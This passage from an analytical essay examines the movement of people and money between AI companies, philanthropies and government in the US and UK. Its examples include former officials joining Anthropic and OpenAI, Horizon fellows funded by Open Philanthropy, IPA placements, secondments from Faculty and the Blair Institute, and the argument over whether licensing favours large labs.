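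Other people have moved between the institute and the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, joined Anthropic in March 2025, soon after leaving government. In April 2026 the Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, who had recently worked at Anthropic, to run CAISI, but then appointed Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's science office, instead. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) linked the reversal to Anthropic's conflict with the administration, although the department said only that it wanted to go in a different direction. Fall resigned after three months without giving a reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

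### When power changes hands

On 1 March 2026, Sacks wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". He was commenting on a 2024 interview in which Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said that Biden officials had planned to confine AI to two or three large companies and protect them from competition. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, reported the post and presented the jobs as following from that plan. It would be a serious revolving-door case if officials had made such a plan and then taken jobs at a company it favoured. But the account of the plan relies on Andreessen's memory of private meetings, and he invests in Anthropic's rivals.

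Sacks was right that several former Biden officials had gone to Anthropic. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* had named Kelly, the national security official Tarun Chhabra and the Senate liaison Benjamin Merkel, and listed Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, as an adviser to the company. Buchanan had come to the White House from a university research centre, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes. But by the Revolving Door Project's count, OpenAI has hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic, and Sacks's post did not mention it.

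Later in March, Sacks said that Anthropic had hired "political operatives" and was itself a political operation. The company did not immediately respond, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Slams Anthropic As 'Ruthless' Amid Pentagon Clash*. Anthropic's public answers to Sacks have mostly concerned its policies. In October 2025, he accused it of seeking regulatory capture after it supported a California law requiring AI developers to be more open about safety. Co-founder Jack Clark replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and stated its differences in a "fact-forward way", The Decoder reported. Amodei said that managing AI should be a matter of "policy over politics".

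Fox News found both Republicans and Democrats on Anthropic's staff, including people who had worked for Trump, George W. Bush and Republican members of Congress. Josh Hodges, who sits on one of Anthropic's advisory councils and used to advise the Republican House Speaker, defended the company as "putting America first".

The Information, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff had aggravated Trump officials working on AI. The company nearly hired a Republican to lead its government relations, but called it off and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama White House.

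Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost revenue when that senator left office. Biden's officials lost nearly all their political colleagues at once, and Anthropic hired several of them afterwards, which counts against the theory that companies hire officials for their contacts. Some contacts would have remained, though, among career officials and in Congress. Anthropic may have wanted the officials' knowledge of national security, or people who shared its views on AI risk. The timing also fits the Revolving Door Project's explanation that companies are preparing for the next Democratic president.

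OpenAI hired more Biden officials than Anthropic did and still had a better relationship with Trump's White House, which suggests that party ties alone do not decide how a company fares. Anthropic's worst dispute with the administration was over a Pentagon contract, because the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March, a federal judge temporarily blocked that decision as probably unlawful.

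Companies seem to adjust their hiring as elections approach. In September 2026, OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, to handle government outreach in the Northeast. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) noted that the expansion came as efforts to regulate AI were growing in both parties. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* (2026) also mentioned the prospect of a Democratic House, which could investigate technology companies.

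### From Westminster to the labs

Britain has fewer documented moves, but they involve more senior people. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* traces the pattern to Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who joined Facebook in 2018.

| Person | Public role | Company | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Clegg | Deputy prime minister | Facebook, now Meta | Three years |
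| George Osborne | Chancellor | OpenAI | Nine years |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | Anthropic and Microsoft | Fifteen months |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff | Anthropic | Under two years |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of a state research agency | Anthropic | Almost none |

Clifford's move in September 2026 was the quickest. He had helped organise the 2023 AI Safety Summit and written the government's January 2025 plan for expanding the use of AI.

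Sunak's case has attracted the most attention because he hosted that summit and created the taskforce that became the UK's AI testing institute. He took both advisory jobs in October 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted former ministers' jobs, told him not to lobby the government for either company, advise on bids for government contracts or use confidential information from his time in office.

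The two-year lobbying ban began when Sunak left office in July 2024 and ended in July 2026, so it covered only about the first nine months of the jobs. During the ban, he could still explain to Anthropic how ministers think about AI. City AM argues that companies want this kind of understanding as well as access, and says Booth-Smith knows from the inside how the civil service handles AI policy.

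No public evidence shows that Sunak favoured either company while in office. He set up a body to test Anthropic's models before release, which a company hoping to avoid scrutiny might not have wanted. But Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded lab, so a government that takes testing seriously could suit it better than it suits its competitors.

### Staffing the UK's AI Security Institute

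The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and took its present name in 2025. It needed people who could test models that only a few companies knew how to build. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and later became the prime minister's AI adviser as well.

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, made the case for such hiring in its first progress report. He wrote that the department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI when he arrived. A government in that position must largely accept what companies tell it about their own models, which also gives industry influence.

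The institute has advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what a leading researcher can earn at a lab. People who accept such a pay cut probably care about the work, but they also know that a former employer could pay them several times as much if they returned. The institute also relies on the labs' cooperation for early access to models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them whoever it employs.

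Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic. Before he took the post, the government had him agree to sell his personal stakes in companies building frontier models. This was stricter than Sacks's waivers because it removed the financial interest. Selling shares can't remove friendships or assumptions, and an investor like Hogarth usually has other holdings that rise and fall with the industry. For those, a government has to rely on disclosure and recusal from particular decisions.

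### The rules on leaving office

American law is strictest about specific disputes and deals. A former official may never represent anyone before the government on a contract, investigation or lawsuit that she worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not lobby their old agency. For cabinet members and a few others, the period lasts two years and the ban extends to lobbying senior officials across the executive branch.

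These rules are poorly suited to AI policy. Clara Weiss's testing rules would apply to every frontier lab, and American law generally does not treat such broad rules as a matter between specific parties. The lifetime ban would not stop a US official in her position from lobbying on rules she wrote, and after a year she could contact her old office about them. The one-year ban had expired for all of Biden's senior officials by January 2026, seven months before the Revolving Door Project published its list.

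Biden had required his appointees to sign a stricter pledge, which extended the ban on contacting their former agency to two years and, for one year, restricted behind-the-scenes help with lobbying. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked the order requiring the pledge. Federal ethics rules generally require officials who come from industry to recuse themselves for a year from matters in which a former employer is a party. This restriction largely does not cover policies that affect the whole industry.

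Britain relies on conditions attached to each job. Former ministers must seek advice on any post they take within two years of leaving office, and the usual conditions resemble those set for Sunak. The advisory committee could publicly criticise a breach but could not punish anyone, and the government abolished it in October 2025. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles former ministers, while the Civil Service Commission handles the most senior officials and special advisers. Former ministers who seriously break the rules may have to repay their severance money, which is a small deterrent compared with a technology company's salary.

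The new system still has no general legal ban on lobbying after office. Departments decide on applications from their own less senior civil servants, including most of the AI Security Institute's technical staff, who know how its tests work.

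## Do outside-funded fellows and seconded staff raise the same problem?

Outside organisations can also pay for people who work inside government, either as policy fellows or on secondment, a temporary posting in which someone works for one organisation while still employed by another. They can help write rules while they depend on outside funding, so restrictions on what officials do after leaving office come too late to address this worry.

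An American AI policy fellowship typically works like this:

1. A foundation or wealthy donor gives money to a nonprofit.
2. The nonprofit chooses fellows, trains them and helps them find a host, which may be a government office or a think tank.
3. The host supervises the fellow for a fixed term while the nonprofit pays the salary.
4. The fellow looks for a permanent job, sometimes with the same host.

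The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and state governments. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), lists the conditions. The agency and the lending organisation sign a written agreement, and the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. An assignment lasts up to two years and may be extended for two more. Borrowed staff must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days, and agencies should not offer them permanent jobs. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to them, so they may not work on matters in which the lender has a financial interest.

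The Senate bars fellows from work that touches the interests of the company or industry paying them, and supervisors must report who pays each fellow and how much, according to POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. The House ethics manual forbids duties that benefit the sponsor, as POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* explains. These rules are easier to apply to a company that wants a contract or a tax break than to a foundation that wants Congress to take a particular kind of risk more seriously.

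An outside salary doesn't prove outside control, though critics often treat it as proof, because the payer may not choose the person, direct the work or provide the next job. Suppose a foundation pays for Clara Weiss's post at the ministry. If the ministry recruited her and her manager sets her tasks, the foundation has little say over her drafts. If the foundation picked her because she shares its views, it has already influenced the ministry, even if it never contacts her again. And if she hopes the foundation will pay for her next job, she has a reason to please it whatever her manager wants.

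### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

The accusation became prominent in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long funded work on catastrophic AI risk and has close links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

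The money for the fellows went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that started in 2022 with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Each of the three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

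Some critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to hypothetical disasters and away from present harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. Others objected to the funder's ties to frontier labs. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one of its senior staff, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board.

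Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. He called the arrangement the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes too far, because a foundation funded the fellows and most of the ties to industry belonged to the people behind it. But his narrower point about backers who might gain applies to Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, though Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from them into philanthropy.

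Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He denied that financial interests motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees.

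The evidence on whether the fellowship selected for particular views is mixed. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed ideological diversity and said candidates did not need any particular worldview. Even without screening, a fellowship in AI and biosecurity will tend to attract people who worry about both.

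Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised his fellow, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow did little on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow full-time, and said the fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. These answers are in the offices' interest, but Politico did not identify a provision that a fellow had written or changed. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on licensing, and Senator Mike Rounds's office, which also hosted a fellow, did not respond.

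David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. He thought using Horizon as an intermediary looked like an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to the original funder. Disclosure would help even if every fellow were independent, because a senator could judge their advice with the funding in mind.

### Horizon since the investigation

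Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That year Moskovitz also transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. He no longer stands to get richer from those shares, but the charity would have more to give away if Anthropic prospered.

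Horizon helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in its first three years, according to its own 2025 review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to describe the programme as a tool of one party. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about EA and chip export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

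Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which people deposit money and recommend where it should go, and the filings name the fund rather than the donor. Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), but that policy still allows gifts from people who own shares in AI labs.

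Horizon's other main safeguard is that the host decides what a fellow does. Horizon also says it takes no policy positions. But it now supports people outside its fellowships. A participant in its Career Accelerator, a part-time training programme, can request up to $100,000, which may cover "unpaid or underpaid policy roles", according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Horizon judges requests by how much the money would help the applicant's policy career. A participant who takes such a role in government would depend on outside money much as a fellow does.

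The charity evaluator Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, found that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service (*Horizon Institute for Public Service*). This counts against the fear that fellows use government as a route to a well-paid job at a lab. It also means a donor's choice of whom to train can affect government long after the grant ends. The finding is in tension with the personnel office's instruction that agencies should not use placements under the Personnel Act to help people change careers.

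### Chip exports and Ben Buchanan

The Washington Examiner has looked most closely for the network's influence in restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic and many effective altruists support. One Horizon fellow worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them.

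Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. That silence is weak evidence that the fellow was involved, and Banks, a Republican who is hawkish on China, probably didn't need a fellow to suggest the bill.

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published a better-documented case. Jason Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and used the Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, to help with AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip restrictions. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them.

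Documents the newspaper obtained under freedom of information law show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked for the government, and that the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore covered the cost, and the White House directed his work. Moskovitz had helped fund Buchanan's previous workplace and had invested in Anthropic around the time Buchanan entered government.

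The claim that either fact influenced the chip policy is only an inference. The article acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". National security officials also had their own reasons to keep advanced chips from China's military. Buchanan's later role as an adviser to Anthropic gives critics another reason for suspicion, but it cannot show what he was thinking when he worked on the restrictions.

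The conflict-of-interest law applies to the financial interests of the lending organisation, in this case Georgetown, but on its face does not cover the investments of the lender's donors, so it would not have settled the matter.

The evidence of influence is stronger for RAND, a large research organisation that Matheny has led since leaving the White House. At an internal meeting in October 2023, he said RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND told Politico that its guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions. Matheny's remark suggests the White House used RAND's work, though a leader has reason to exaggerate his organisation's importance to his own staff. The remark does not show that RAND would have reached different conclusions with another funder.

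Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a much broader accusation in July 2024. He wrote to four agencies that "large AI technology companies" were influencing Biden's AI policy from inside through the Personnel Act (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*). His examples were Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who had funded posts for associates in the White House science office. These examples involved individual billionaires with interests in technology rather than companies. Cruz's complaint about secrecy had stronger support. Agencies need not report these assignments to the personnel office, and federal auditors at GAO found that the office lacks complete and accurate data on the scheme.

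### The Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute and Faculty

In Britain, the organisations paying for such staff have included an AI company. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported for openDemocracy that three organisations had sent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT): Faculty, which sells AI software and consultancy; the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy; and the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford.

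According to Shone, the Blair Institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded that person straight back to the same job. The official appears to be Laura Gilbert, who founded the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and left in January 2025. Gilbert said instead that the Ellison Institute had seconded her, and that she had returned briefly to help an interim successor take over. OpenUK's biography, *Dr Laura Gilbert*, describes a job at the Ellison Institute with one day a week at the Blair Institute and another at the department. After four months she left the department again to become the Blair Institute's head of AI.

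Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, finances both institutes, so the dispute over her employer makes little difference to where the money came from. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reports that his foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million to the Blair Institute since 2021. If Gilbert's account is right, the arrangement had the ordinary purpose of giving a new manager a handover. Shone objects that it exposed a potential loophole. British rules are meant to stop former civil servants from lobbying old colleagues, but a secondee works beside those colleagues and doesn't need to lobby them.

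A more recent departure shows how much contact the rules allow. Liam Wilkinson, the department's head of AI incubation, left on 31 March 2026 and joined the Blair Institute as an engineer 13 days later. DSIT (2026) banned him from lobbying the government for the institute for one year. But he may deal with the government on work "aligned with government policy" and contact the department to maintain day-to-day relationships. The institute advises ministers on carrying out their own plans, so those exceptions could cover much of its work. The government merged the department with the business department in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026).

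Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser at the Blair Institute, spent 11 months in the department from November 2024 while the institute paid him. Shone wrote that Westgarth claimed a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford wrote for the government. But in the part of his LinkedIn profile that openDemocracy quotes, Westgarth said only that he advised "on delivering" the plan, which may mean that he helped carry out decisions others had already made. The institute said Westgarth had announced the secondment at the time.

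During the 2024 election campaign, Faculty lent a member of staff to Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, for one day a week over two months. Kyle then became technology secretary, and that October Faculty sent someone to his department for four months. Since the election, the company has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. They came from the education and housing ministries, and openDemocracy did not show that either secondee had anything to do with them. The government declined to say what the second secondee had worked on.

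| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Tie to AI companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | $97 million, 2019–2021 | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | Washington Examiner |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $15.5 million, 2023 | Same | Politico |
| Good Ventures | Horizon | $11.8 million, 2023 | Same | Washington Examiner |
| Larry Ellison's foundation | Tony Blair Institute | At least £257 million given or pledged since 2021 | Ellison founded Oracle | Geoghegan and Bulman |
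| Faculty | Peter Kyle's office | Staff time valued at £36,000, 2024 | Faculty sells AI services | openDemocracy |

Faculty contributed by far the least, but its conflict of interest is the plainest. The company sells AI services to government, and its secondee remained on its staff while working in the department that sets AI policy. Moskovitz could gain from CSET's work only if the research changed a policy and that change then raised Anthropic's value. Ellison's case falls between the two, because Oracle sells technology to governments but the Blair Institute is a separate organisation.

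The British government replied that it would "make no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry, and that the usual ethics rules apply to every secondee. Zwetsloot makes a similar argument for fellowships, saying that government offices need technical experts partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, though he would prefer permanent staff. This is a good argument for paying experts from public funds, but it is less persuasive for borrowing them from a company that sells to the government.

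### Do safety rules protect the largest labs?

The most serious accusation against the Horizon network is that it might produce rules that favour large companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help these companies by promoting licences for advanced AI. She argued that only some companies could meet the conditions, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Marc Andreessen shares her worry about protection for a few large companies, though he wants less regulation and she wants more regulation of the harms that AI already causes. Cruz also wrote, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that Biden's AI order would "protect powerful and established AI companies".

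Levine answered that rules for frontier models would impose costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller developers with less dangerous systems. He and Raji may both be right, about different competitors. A licence might, for example, cost $20 million a year and apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million on training a model. A university that spends $1 million would pay nothing, as Levine says. A start-up that has raised $150 million to build its first frontier model would need about 13% more money, while a lab that spends $5 billion would need 0.4% more. Such a licence would spare small developers but make it harder for them to catch up with the leaders.

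The 2023 licensing proposals are also a test of the funder's motives, because people with Open Philanthropy support openly argued for them. Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee. Paul Scharre, a researcher whose work at the Center for a New American Security had received a grant from the foundation, also advocated it. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, wrote a detailed proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it was unfinished.

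The two labs with ties to the funder disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI developers, which fits Raji's suspicion that OpenAI would benefit. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and in September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that oversees its public mission. If these advocates were working for Anthropic's commercial interests, they chose a policy that Clark publicly rejected.

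That is good evidence that they acted from conviction, although one public statement from Clark cannot show what everyone at Anthropic wanted. A sincere advocate can still support a rule that helps the largest companies, so conviction doesn't answer Raji's argument about competition. It also doesn't answer critics who think that a few donors have too much influence over which risks Congress hears about. Congress did not adopt the licensing plan, so its effect on competition remains a prediction.
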